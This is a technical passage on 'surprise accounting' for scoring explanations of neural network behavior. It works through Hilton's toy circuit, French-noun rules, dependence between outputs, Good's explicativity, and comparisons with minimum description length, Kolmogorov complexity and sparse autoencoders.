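| Correlation $r$ | Information gain per input, in bits | Inputs needed for the gain to pass 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 1,104 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 4.48 | 2 |

The information gain grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. If one wire is an exact copy of the other, that fact counts as infinitely many bits by information gain, although it is one of the simplest possible facts about a network and takes few bits to describe.

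This problem did not arise for the gates because they are fixed. The network has one final gate, so we learn its type once. Wires take new values with every input, so a fact about them gives information each time. Someone who uses information gain therefore has to decide how many inputs to count. Most correlations add almost no bits for a single input, but a correlation of 0.5 adds about 208,000 bits over a million inputs.

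Daniels tried to derive one measure from the other by assuming that the code for explanations is so efficient that each bit added to the explanation removes exactly one bit of residual surprise. The extra length of an explanation then equals its information gain. He noted that the derivation depends on this assumption, and he ended up skeptical that information gain is a reasonable measure at all. In the example above, 8 bits of text provide 0.21 bits of information per input at $r = 0.5$, so the two quantities are equal only at about 39 inputs.

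### Facts that follow from other facts

Hilton's circuit also shows what goes wrong if we measure the gain on wires while ignoring what the reader already knows. The two wires into its final gate always disagree. By default they would disagree half the time, so pointing this out gains 1 bit per input, or 256 bits in all, which equals the surprise of the whole behavior.

For a bare observation this is a fair price. Someone who checks the two wires on every input and reports that they always differ has replaced 256 coincidences at the output with 256 coincidences one step earlier. But the price is absurd for a reader who already knows that the two halves of the circuit are opposites, because the disagreement follows from that. We avoid the problem if we charge for each statement according to how improbable it is *given the statements before it*:

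$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(A)} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(B \mid A)} = \log_2\frac{1}{P(A \text{ and } B)}.$$

A statement that follows from earlier ones has probability 1 given them, so it adds 0 bits. The order of the statements doesn't change the total. For example, stating that all eight pairs of input wires differ adds 8 bits, and then stating that the number of differing pairs is even adds none. In the reverse order, stating that the number is even adds 1 bit, and stating that all eight pairs differ adds the other 7.

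Hilton follows this rule, counting 15 bits for the pattern of NOTs and none for the correlations he computes from it. Description length gives the same result if we leave the consequences out of the text and let the estimator compute them. Scoring an explanation by the amount of computation it requires does the opposite, because it counts the work of deriving the consequences.

If deriving consequences adds no bits to the score, however, the score fails in a different way. Every output of a circuit is a consequence of its gates and wires. In Hilton's reference class, writing down the whole circuit takes 45 bits, and an estimator can then run it on all 256 inputs and leave no residual surprise. This explanation would score 45 bits, far better than the 107 bits for pointing out the final OR, even though it offers no insight. Writing out and running a cryptographic hash function would also beat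 treating its output as random, so long as the function took fewer than 256 bits to describe.

Pure arithmetic is an extreme case. The sixth decimal digit of the square root of 101 couldn't have been anything but 5, so it involves no coincidence and adds no surprise. An explanation could include the computation of all twenty digits in ARC's example sum without adding any bits.

### What the estimator already contains

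Daniels reduced the problem to a single bit with an example in which the circuit's estimator accepts one instruction, a switch with two positions. The estimator either gives each output a probability of one half of being TRUE or uses the measured answer. An explanation that sets the switch to "measured" takes 1 bit to write and leaves no residual surprise, so the total is 1 bit instead of 23. The score doesn't count the rest of the information, which has moved into the estimator.

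The same thing can happen by accident. Consider a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers, and suppose we want the average of its output over random inputs. By default an estimator takes the average of a product to be the product of the averages. This ignores the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, which measures how far two wires $a$ and $b$ tend to rise and fall together. An explanation can fill in a table of marks, where $\pi_{ab} = 1$ tells the estimator to include the covariance of $a$ and $b$. The estimate for their product is then

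$$\mu_c = \mu_a \mu_b + \pi_{ab}\,\sigma_{ab}.$$

A circuit with 100 wires has 4,950 pairs of wires, so a table with one bit per pair, marking whether to include its covariance, takes 4,950 bits. A different estimator could have a single switch that turns on all the covariances, and it would reach the same estimate as a table that includes every pair, using only 1 bit. A third could include one pair by default and require bits only for the others. Nobody has a principled way to decide which parts belong to the estimator and which to the explanation.

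Daniels's remedy is to count computation. Each covariance adds terms to the arithmetic, so the table with every mark filled in and the single switch have the same count. The switch for the measured answer now has a high count, because measuring means running 15 gates on 256 inputs, or 3,840 gate evaluations. The full explanation of the circuit needs only 23 checks on pairs of wires, pairs of gates and the final gate.

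In 2024, Christiano and colleagues described surprise accounting as "penalizing arguments for each computation presented in the argument". That differs from Hilton's original scoring, which penalized coincidences but not the estimator's computation of correlations. They wanted the penalty to discourage cherry-picking, where someone selects true facts that push an estimate in one direction. For the sum of twenty digits, for instance, presenting only the digit for 104, which is 9, would raise the estimate from 90 to 94.5, though the true sum is 78. They acknowledged that the penalty wouldn't stop an estimator from being misled this way, but it would help a search for good explanations, because short ones would score better than exhaustive calculations.

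Adding operations to a total in bits requires a conversion rate, and the result depends on the rate chosen. If each check or gate evaluation in the circuit counts as $c$ bits, the switch totals $1 + 3840c$ and the full explanation totals $23 + 23c$. The switch has the lower total whenever $c$ is below about 0.006 bits. At 1 bit per operation it scores 3,841, which is worse than no explanation. Neither ARC nor Daniels has proposed a rate. Daniels hopes that the three measures will turn out to be aspects of one quantity. Meanwhile, he suggests using description length or information gain to search for explanations with a fixed estimator, and the amount of computation to compare estimators. By his rough count, a method that carries a probability distribution once through a network of $n$ layers takes $n$ layer calculations, while one that fits its distributions to $N$ sampled inputs takes $n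 \cdot N$.

Counting operations also misses precomputed answers. An estimator whose program includes a table of the circuit's 256 outputs does almost no arithmetic. To exclude this, one has to count the length of the estimator's program or require people to fix the estimator before they see the network. A fixed estimator can still include an instruction to run any network it receives, so the rule on computation is still necessary.

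Banning measurement would also avoid the problem, but such a ban is hard to define. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022 that plain random sampling meets their definition of an estimator, though it doesn't show why a circuit behaves as it does. Ruling out randomness doesn't help, because a fixed but random-looking choice of inputs gives equally good estimates without explaining any more. They wanted to allow only "deductive" estimators, which build up an answer from the structure of the calculation, but could not define the term formally. ARC's working rule in 2026 is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. That rules out sampling but not Daniels's switch, because running all 256 inputs leaves no behavior unseen.

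ARC now limits computation instead of converting it into bits. In a 2026 comment on David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a researcher who had returned to ARC described a family of estimators $G_m$, where $m$ is the amount of computation each may use. For a network with random weights, $G_m$ should do well with no explanation. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that lets $G_m$ answer typical questions about it. Setting the limit below the computation needed to run every input disables the switch. ARC's matching sampling principle gives a standard for how well estimators should do within the limit by comparing them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

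The explanation has to serve for many questions, so its author can't tailor it to one answer. But someone can still tailor a question to what they have already seen. For example, a person with a record of a thousand coin tosses can pick out twenty that landed heads and ask whether those twenty all did. The answer carries 20 bits of surprise only because of how the person chose the question. ARC allows for this by letting the explanation grow with the question, so a question that takes $n$ bits to specify may need another $n$ bits of explanation.

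## Counting what the explanation leaves unexplained

An explanation rarely settles everything a network does. If a reader of the explanation gives probability $p_i$ to the network's $i$-th output, and treats all $N$ outputs as independent, their surprises add up:

$$\text{residual surprise} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

In Hilton's circuit, every output had the same $p_i$. An explanation of a trained network usually gets some outputs right and others wrong, so it has to be compared with explanations that also list the wrong ones or add a rule to cover them.

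### Rules, exceptions and lookup tables

Suppose someone asks a language model whether each of 1,024 French nouns is feminine, and it says yes to about half of them. The behavior to explain is the model's list of answers, including any wrong ones. With no explanation, each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the total is 1,024 bits, all of it surprise. A lookup table of all the answers leaves no surprise but takes 1,024 bits to describe, so its total is also 1,024 bits.

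Now suppose someone finds a structure in the weights that makes the model lean toward yes for nouns ending in -e. It takes 40 bits to state, including how reliable it is, and it predicts the model's answer 95 percent of the time. Each success carries $\log_2(1/0.95) \approx 0.07$ bits and each failure $\log_2(1/0.05) \approx 4.3$ bits, so the residual surprise is

$$1024 \cdot \left(0.95 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.95} + 0.05 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.05}\right) \approx 293 \text{ bits}.$$

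The total is 333 bits, about a third of the lookup table's. The 51 or so failures supply 221 of the 293 bits.

The stated reliability has to match how often the rule actually works. If it were 99 percent while the rule still failed 5 percent of the time, the residual surprise would rise to 354 bits. If it were 100 percent, the first failure would have probability zero and the residual surprise would be infinite.

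Adding a list of the 51 exceptions to the explanation would remove the residual surprise, but the list takes almost exactly as many bits as the surprise it removes. Naming the exceptions one at a time takes 10 bits each, or 510 bits, but this also encodes their order, which doesn't matter. Specifying only which 51 nouns they are takes 288 bits, and specifying that there are 51 takes another 10, which brings the total to 338 bits.

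A second rule does much better. Say that another 60 bits describe how the model treats endings such as -age, which are mostly masculine, and that the two rules together fail on only 1 percent of the nouns:

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Residual surprise | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A list of every answer | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| One rule, right 95% of the time | 40 | 293 | 333 |
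| One rule and a list of its exceptions | 338 | 0 | 338 |
| Two rules, right 99% of the time | 100 | 83 | 183 |

The second rule takes 60 bits to state and removes 210 bits of surprise. An addition to an explanation is worth making if it removes more bits than it adds, so a rule can be worth adding without being very accurate. Compared with the lookup table, a rule that is right 60 percent of the time is worth having if it takes fewer than 30 bits to state, and one that is right 55 percent of the time has to fit in 7 bits.

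A lookup table is good enough when every rule anyone can find fails this test. That would happen if the model had learned the genders one by one and its answers followed no pattern. Training would then have had to fix 1,024 separate yes/no facts, which takes as many bits of selection as the table contains, so by Hilton's stopping test there would be no reason to expect a better explanation. A table can also be the best explanation for part of a behavior. The two rules leave about ten answers unexplained, and if the model memorized those nouns, no explanation of them would beat a ten-line table. Listing them takes about 88 bits and leaving them as surprises takes 83, so the two options score almost the same.

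### How many inputs to count

The choice of 1,024 nouns was arbitrary, and it affects which explanation scores best. The first rule takes 40 bits to state and saves 0.71 bits per answer, so it lowers the total only if there are at least 57 nouns. The second rule takes another 60 bits and saves a further 0.21 bits per answer, so it needs at least 292.

| Number of nouns | Nothing | One rule | Two rules |
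|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 54 | 104 |
| 100 | 100 | 69 | 108 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 333 | 183 |

Hilton could sum over every possible input because his circuit has only 256. There are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. If we summed over all of them, an improvement of a billionth of a bit per prompt would justify an explanation as long as anyone could write. If the inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many, and the sum may not be finite.

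Averaging the residual surprise instead of summing it errs in the opposite direction. With no explanation, the average residual surprise of a yes/no answer is 1 bit, so an explanation can save at most 1 bit, and the 40-bit rule would always add more surprise than it removes. We therefore have to multiply the average by some number of inputs before adding it to the surprise of the explanation. A sensible choice is the number of training examples, since training could only select for what those examples rewarded. Other choices are possible, so a score should be reported with the number used.

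Counting inputs also assumes that each one adds new information. If someone asked about every noun twice, in the singular and the plural, and the model always gave the same answer to both, the residual surprise of any explanation would double even though nobody had learned anything new. This assumption matters a great deal for Hilton's circuit.

### Outputs that are numbers

Yes/no answers are easy to score because a reader's guess about one is already a probability. If the outputs are real numbers, each exact value has probability zero, and so infinite surprise. The usual fix is to round the outputs. Suppose a rough explanation takes 50 bits and predicts 100 outputs with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1. If we round to two decimals, the residual surprise averages 5.4 bits per output and the total is about 587 bits. With three decimals, the total is about 919 bits.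 An explanation that takes 700 bits but gives every output exactly has no residual surprise at either precision, so it scores worse than the rough one at two decimals and better at three.

Replacing probabilities with the height of the bell curve doesn't help. That height depends on the units, and it can exceed 1, which makes the surprise negative. In this example, a perfectly predicted output would have a surprise of about −2 bits.

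An estimator may also return a single number with no error estimate. Suppose a network's loss is 2.30 and the estimator returns 2.35. To turn the gap into bits, we need a spread around the estimate. If we use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 and round to two decimals, the true loss carries 4.4 bits of surprise. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives about 18 bits because the spread is too narrow, and 0.5 gives 7 because it is too wide. The best spread is about the size of the actual error, but someone who picks it after seeing the error has used a free parameter and should count the bits needed to specify it.

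When the behavior is a single number, the reader's default guess about that number determines how much there is to explain. Suppose that 973 of the model's 1,024 answers agree with the dictionary. If the reader initially considers every score from 0 to 1,024 equally likely, this score carries 10 bits of surprise, so an explanation longer than 10 bits can't reduce the total. If the reader instead expects a coin toss on each noun, the chance of scoring 973 or better is about one in $2^{736}$, which is about 736 bits of surprise. Explaining "the loss is L" therefore calls for a detailed account of the network only if the default makes a low loss very unlikely before the reader learns why the network achieves it.

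### Behavior that is only hoped for

So far, people have explained behaviors they already knew the model had, but nobody knows in advance whether a safety property such as "the model never does some bad thing" holds.

The first of Hilton's two ways around this is to explain a rate that sampling can establish, and he thinks it would work for his circuit. Someone who had tested only some inputs might be confident only that the output is TRUE at least 99 percent of the time, and he expects the 23-bit explanation to still be the best one for that weaker claim. We can check this by scoring the other explanations in his post on the same claim, which allows at most 2 FALSE outputs out of 256. The total surprise is then 241 bits with no explanation, about 95 with the final OR gate, and about 96 with the pattern of NOTs as well. The full explanation still totals 23 bits, far fewer than the others,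 and it shows that the output is TRUE on all 256 inputs.

This worked because the explanation that took the fewest bits for the common case also covered the rare ones. The score does little to reward explanations for covering rare cases. If a model fails on one in a million inputs, there is a 37 percent chance that a million random tests will all be clean, and it takes about three million clean tests to be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower. A million clean tests carry 1.4 bits of surprise under an explanation that allows a one-in-a-million failure, and none under an explanation that rules it out. The second explanation therefore scores better only if ruling out the failure takes less than 1.4 extra bits.

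Hilton also suggested explaining the model's loss and then refocusing the explanation on the rare cases. He compared the second step to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a narrower purpose. The second step adds only the bits needed to describe the changes to the explanation.

The second step is necessary because the average loss hardly depends on rare events. If a one-in-a-million failure adds 10 to the loss when it happens, the average goes up by only 0.00001, so an explanation could get the average right to three decimals and be entirely wrong about the failure. Explaining the loss still helps if the rare behavior uses the same machinery as the common behavior, as in the circuit, where one mirrored structure determines all the outputs. But if a model has a separate mechanism for a rare trigger, an explanation of its ordinary loss can leave out that mechanism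 and still be accurate.

### Are the 256 outputs independent?

Hilton computes the residual surprise of his circuit by multiplying the surprise of one output by 256. That would be right for 256 different random circuits, each run on one input, but he is explaining the behavior of one circuit run on 256 inputs. Its outputs depend on one another because they come from the same gates.

To see how strongly, take a random circuit from his reference class and flip one of its eight inputs. In each half the change has to get through three gates, and each gate passes it on with probability 1/2, since the other wire into the gate is equally likely to block it or let it through. So each half changes with probability 1/8. The final gate's output changes half the time when one half changes, and half the time when both do. Altogether the output changes with probability

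$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = \tfrac{15}{128},$$

or about 12 percent, where independence would make it 50 percent. Once we know that a circuit outputs TRUE on one input, a TRUE on a neighboring input carries about 0.18 bits of surprise, not 1 bit.

The layout is simple enough to compute the chance that all 256 outputs are TRUE together. The calculation that gave 4.9 percent for random circuits also works for someone who has part of the explanation, with a different starting value. If $p$ is the chance that two partners cover each other (at least one is TRUE on every input), each layer of gates still turns it into $p/2 + p^2/4$. For someone who knows the pattern of NOTs, $p$ starts at 1 instead of one half, because partner wires from the inputs always disagree. (The matching NOTs further in don't change this, because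 moving them back to the inputs leaves the pattern there intact.) Three layers take $p$ to 0.75, then 0.516, then 0.324. The final gate is an OR, so the circuit always outputs TRUE with probability 0.324, the chance that its two halves cover each other. The residual surprise is therefore 1.6 bits, compared with 91 in Hilton's calculation.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Residual surprise, outputs taken together | Total, outputs taken together | Total, outputs treated as independent |
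|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOTs match | 16 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 107.17 |
| Also how the ANDs and ORs match | 23 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

The order of the four explanations reverses. The one that proves the circuit always outputs TRUE is now the worst, and giving no explanation ties for the best.

### Why saying nothing wins

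This is not a quirk of the circuit. Let $A$ be any behavior and $E$ any explanation, and take all the probabilities from one coherent distribution. The behavior is at least as likely as the behavior and the explanation together, so

$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } E) = P(E) \cdot P(A \mid E).$$

In bits, the surprise of $A$ alone is at most the surprise of $E$ plus the residual surprise of $A$ given $E$. But those two add up to the total surprise of $E$, so no explanation can beat the empty one. The gap between them is exactly

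$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(E \mid A)},$$

the surprise of finding the explanation true when we already know the behavior. For the full explanation of the circuit it is 18.7 bits, because only about one in 413,000 of the always-TRUE circuits has mirrored halves of this kind. For the final OR gate it is zero. Neither half of the circuit can be always TRUE by itself, so an always-TRUE circuit must end in an OR, and pointing the gate out adds nothing to what the behavior implies.

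The same argument applies to the French nouns, where the rules seemed to do well. If one distribution gives the first rule a probability of $2^{-40}$, and gives the model's answers a probability of $2^{-293}$ once the rule is known, then it gives the answers a probability of at least $2^{-333}$ without any explanation. The empty explanation scored 1,024 only because its reader gave each answer a probability of one half, without considering that the model might follow a rule. The 691 bits that the rule saved are the difference between this reader and one who had considered all the rules a model might follow.

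Surprise accounting therefore rewards explanations only relative to an estimator that assumes independence or is limited in some other way. This fits the idea behind it, since a perfect reasoner does not need explanations. The joint calculation is also infeasible for most networks. It was easy here because each input enters each half only once, so the two wires into any gate within a half are independent. For a large trained network, nobody knows how to compute the probability that a random network of the same kind behaves the same way.

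But a total in bits doesn't measure how rare a behavior is among random circuits. The final OR gate has a total of 107 bits, which would suggest one circuit in $2^{107}$, but one random circuit in twenty behaves like this. A better estimator can also shrink the advantage of a good explanation without changing the explanation or the network. For example, an estimator that used the 12 percent figure would give the empty explanation far fewer than 256 bits. The joint score for the empty explanation agrees better with the stopping test than the other score does, because its 4.3 bits equal the amount of selection done by a random search.

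### Good's discount

In 1968, long before anyone applied this problem to neural networks, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two meanings of "explanatory power", or how well a hypothesis explains a piece of evidence. In the weak sense, it is the number of bits by which the hypothesis reduces the surprise of the evidence. Irrelevant additions don't affect this number, so a theory of gravity combined with a claim about someone's shoe size explains the tides as well as the theory alone. In the strong sense, irrelevant additions lower the explanatory power.

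Glass (2023), in *Information and Explanatory Goodness*, shows what happens if the clutter counts in full. The reduction in surprise can never exceed the hypothesis's own surprise, because

$$\log_2 \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P(E)} = \log_2 P(E \mid A) \le 0.$$

This is the result about the empty explanation in another form. Good's measure, which he later called *explicativity*, charges only a fraction $\gamma$ of the hypothesis's surprise, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

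$$\log_2 \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A)} - \gamma \log_2 \frac{1}{P(E)}.$$

Some hypotheses can now score above zero. Good considered $\gamma = 1/2$ the simplest choice, and Glass gives a different argument for it. He argues that only what a hypothesis adds to the evidence should count against it. This is its surprise given the evidence, and the hypothesis is a good explanation if it removes more surprise than that. Among Good's measures, only the one with $\gamma = 1/2$ is positive in exactly those cases. One of his examples is a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If it lands tails it must be fair, so the hypothesis that it is fair has zero surprise given the evidence, although it had 1 bit beforehand. The final OR gate also has zero surprise given the evidence, and it removes 1 bit of surprise, so by this criterion it is a good explanation.

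The full explanation of the circuit removes 4.3 bits but adds 18.7. When we take the outputs together, it is the best of the four explanations only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.15, and neither Good's argument nor Glass's supports a value that low.

A discount also rewards explanations that only restate the behavior. Suppose we explain why the circuit always outputs TRUE by saying "the circuit always outputs TRUE". This removes all 4.3 bits of surprise, and only a fraction of those bits count against it, so it beats the full explanation at every value of $\gamma$. No other hypothesis can score higher, since none can remove more surprise or add less to the evidence. The same thing happens with the French nouns if we halve the surprise of the explanation in the earlier table. Listing the first rule's exceptions then lowers its total from 313 bits to 169, although the list explains nothing. Glass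 avoids such cases by applying the measure only to hypotheses that already count as explanations on other grounds. That is reasonable for a philosopher comparing scientific theories, but we can't add this condition to surprise accounting, because Hilton offered the score partly to answer what counts as an explanation.

In 1984 Good and McMichael's *A Pragmatic Modification of Explicativity for the Acceptance of Hypotheses* extended the measure to account for how simple a hypothesis is to use, in addition to the simplicity already reflected in its prior probability. This resembles the proposal to penalize explanations for the computation they require. The extension would not exclude the restatement either, since nothing is simpler to use than a statement of the answer. Under Hilton's method, the restatement scores poorly because a reader who treats the 256 outputs as independent counts "they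 are all TRUE" as 256 separate coincidences, but a matching pair of gates as only one.

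## How the score relates to minimum description length and compression

In 1978 the statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, a rule for choosing between models of the same data. Like Hilton's method, it adds two bit counts in nearly the same way, but the two methods describe different things.

### Two-part codes

Suppose that someone wants to send data $D$ to a friend in as few bits as possible. They can send a hypothesis $H$ first, and then only what the hypothesis leaves open. The best hypothesis, in the notation of Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, minimizes

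$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data for a friend who already has the hypothesis. Minimizing $|H|$ alone would favor a hypothesis too general to fit the data. Minimizing $|D:H|$ alone would favor one that memorizes them.

An efficient code gives an outcome of probability $p$ a message of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so message lengths and surprises are interchangeable. $|D:H|$ is therefore the surprise of the data given the hypothesis, which is the residual surprise. For a network that predicts the next symbol in a text, this is the network's total loss on the text, converted into bits. Conversely, a hypothesis that takes $|H|$ bits to write down acts like one with a prior probability of $2^{-|H|}$.

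The code for hypotheses serves the same purpose as the reference class, and someone has to choose it. Lan and his co-authors write each weight of a network as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. A weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) use the same scheme in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* and point out that a smaller number can take more bits to encode. A weight of 0.1 is 1/10, which takes about 13 bits, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000, which takes 57.

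Hilton's post for the Alignment Research Center compares total surprise with the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), a formula for choosing between statistical models with different numbers of adjustable parameters. For a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ data points, it is, in bits,

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(D \mid \text{best-fitting parameters})}.$$

Each parameter takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to state because $n$ data points usually determine it only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At that precision there are about $\sqrt{n}$ values to choose from, and picking one takes half of $\log_2 n$ bits. Stating the parameter more precisely would waste bits.

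The French-noun rule has one such parameter, its reliability, and with 1,024 nouns the BIC penalty for it is 5 bits. The BIC omits the other 35 of the rule's 40 bits, which specify the choice of this rule over all the others. That omission is fine for comparing a few models written down in advance, but it makes the penalty too small for an explanation found by searching through thousands of rules. For Hilton's circuit, the penalty is too large. If we treat the 23 one-bit facts as parameters and the 256 inputs as data points, it is $\tfrac{23}{2} \cdot 8 = 92$ bits, because the formula treats a choice between AND and OR as if it were a real number.

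| | MDL | BIC | Surprise accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | Length of the hypothesis | $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ per parameter | Surprise of the explanation |
| Second part | Length of the data given the hypothesis | Surprise of the data under the best fit | Residual surprise |
| What somebody has to choose | A code for hypotheses | What counts as a parameter and a data point | A reference class and an estimator |
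| What is fixed | The data | The data | The network and its behavior |

### Replacing a network or explaining it

A commenter asked Hilton how his method differs from MDL. He replied that the same basic idea motivates both, but that MDL selects a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation. For his circuit, the dataset would perhaps be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The best model of those data is a circuit that always outputs TRUE. Built from AND, OR and NOT gates, it could be "$x_1$ OR NOT $x_1$". This takes about 9 bits (1 for the gate, and for each of its two wires, 1 for whether there is a NOT and 3 for which input it carries), and the outputs need no further bits.

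Under MDL, 9 bits are enough to describe the data, while the best of Hilton's explanations takes 23. But the 9-bit description would be the same for every circuit that always outputs TRUE, because the circuit isn't part of the data. An explanation has to be true of the particular circuit. For example, "The final gate is an OR" would be false of a circuit that ended in an AND.

The same thing happens with real networks. Abudy and co-authors built a network by hand that perfectly predicts the symbols in nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)). They then minimized $|H| + |D:H|$ with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that score better. The network shrank from 967 bits to 431, while its fit to the training data barely changed, from 2,581.29 bits to 2,581.07. By MDL the new network is better by 536 bits. But this doesn't explain how the old network worked, except perhaps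 by showing that it was larger than necessary.

Replacing a network can be better than explaining it if you are free to choose the network. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used this principle to find networks small enough that they could prove several correct on every string of a language, however long. This doesn't help with an existing large model that nobody can shrink to a few hundred bits.

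These searches used genetic algorithms because $|H|$ jumps when a weight changes slightly, and gradient descent needs a function that changes smoothly. Hilton hopes to find explanations by gradual adjustment, which is difficult for the same reason wherever an explanation contains discrete choices.

### Codes that name no hypothesis

A two-part code also wastes bits. The sender and the friend can instead agree to average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by $2^{-|H|}$, using a code whose weights add up to at most 1. The resulting message is never longer than the best two-part message, because the average includes that message's hypothesis. For the same reason, no explanation scores better than the empty one when all the probabilities come from one coherent distribution.

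The noun rule shows the difference if we state its reliability to one part in 1,024, which is more precise than 1,024 nouns justify. With 51 failures, the two-part code takes about 302 bits, 10 for the reliability and about 292 for the answers. The mixture over all those reliabilities takes about 298. It saves 4 bits because neighboring reliabilities predict the answers almost as well, and the two-part code uses only one.

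A mixture over every rule a model might follow is the better choice if the only goal is to compress data. But the mixture doesn't single out the rule the model does follow, so explaining the model takes extra bits to specify that rule.

### Kolmogorov complexity

MDL depends on the language used to write hypotheses, and the most general language allows any computer program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the tosses themselves. No algorithm can compute this length for every string, because we can't always tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the string. MDL avoids this problem by using a more limited language for hypotheses.

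A network's weights are also a string, and any improbable property of the network makes that string more compressible. Say that the reference class contains $2^N$ equally likely networks, so that writing one down takes $N$ bits. A property with probability $2^{-k}$ holds for $2^{N-k}$ of them. A program can go through all the networks in a fixed order, keep those that have the property, and print the one with a given number on the list. That number takes only $N-k$ bits, so

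$$K(\text{network}) \le N - k + c,$$

where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is the length of the instructions for listing the networks and testing the property. If the networks aren't equally likely, the saving is the same. Restricting the class to networks with the property multiplies the probability of each one by $2^k$, which takes $k$ bits off its code.

Hilton's circuit takes 45 bits to write down. About one random circuit in twenty always outputs TRUE, so knowing that this one does saves about 4 bits, fewer than the instructions for using that fact would take. The mirrored pattern of gates and NOTs has probability $2^{-23}$, so using it shortens the description to 22 bits plus the bits needed to state the pattern. In this sense, an explanation compresses the circuit, whereas MDL compresses the outputs.

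The inequality also limits how many bits compression can save. The rarest property a 45-bit circuit can have is being that exact circuit, which has probability $2^{-45}$. Compressing the circuit therefore cannot save the 256 bits that Hilton assigns to the empty explanation by treating the outputs as independent.

### Sophistication

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of structure, since random strings score highest. *Sophistication* is meant to count only the structure. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the string and small enough that the string looks like a random member. For a million coin tosses, the set is all strings of a million bits, so the sophistication is close to zero. For Hilton's circuit, a natural set is the $2^{22}$ circuits with the mirrored pattern, so the description of the pattern counts but the 22 free choices do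 not, because they are noise.

The score also leaves out those 22 choices, but it includes structure more selectively than sophistication does. Suppose that all seven gates in the top half were ANDs. A description of the circuit could use this further regularity, which is worth 7 bits, but an explanation of why the circuit always outputs TRUE would not need it, because the two halves are opposites whatever the gates are.

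Neither quantity accounts for running time. The program above may have to go through 35 trillion circuits to use the 4 bits saved by "always outputs TRUE". The mirrored pattern is quick to use because the program only has to copy one half and negate it. Researchers therefore also study time-bounded versions, which allow only programs that finish within a set number of steps. These versions are computable, and a string has low time-bounded complexity exactly when some short program can produce it within that limit.

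### A series of programs

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center proposed using these ideas to point out structure to an estimator. Its best guess was that the way to do this is through "certain types of compression". Besides the argument that strange properties lower Kolmogorov complexity, the center had noticed that when its estimators fail on a network, some time-bounded version of complexity or sophistication seems to be involved.

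Its example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, which learned by playing against itself, without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, plus the random seed, could in principle reproduce the whole network. AlphaZero therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity. But to use the short program, someone must repeat the entire training, and at the end they have only the weights again.

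The proposal adds a longer program that runs faster, then a still longer one that runs faster again, and so on. Together, these programs might be the explanation that the estimator needs. Nobody has written such a series for AlphaZero. An intermediate program might contain some facts about good positions and so need less self-play, but that is a guess.

The short program on its own resembles the explanation that ARC set aside at the start, that the network behaves as it does because somebody trained it. The program would do well on a score based on length alone. The faster programs are longer because they would have to contain what the network learned in training.

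This would also fit ARC's plan to record structure while training adds it to the weights, since the structure may be hard to find in a finished network, as it is in an obfuscated program. ARC suspects that the record of training and the series of programs are closely related, but says it doesn't fully understand the connection. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case, so it would regard good toy examples as a huge win and continued failure to find them as a "huge red flag". Nobody can yet use the idea to compute a score.

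### Sparse autoencoders chosen by description length

Interpretability researchers have used description length as a score on actual networks. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies it to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite the internal values of a larger network, its *activations*, as a sum of a few features from a long dictionary. Researchers usually prefer autoencoders that use few features at a time. The paper instead scores them by how many bits it takes to transmit the activations within a fixed tolerance for error.

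If a typical input uses $L_0$ features out of a dictionary of $D$, and each feature's strength takes $B$ bits, the message takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}.$$

A published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on each token (a word or piece of a word). Identifying the active features and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

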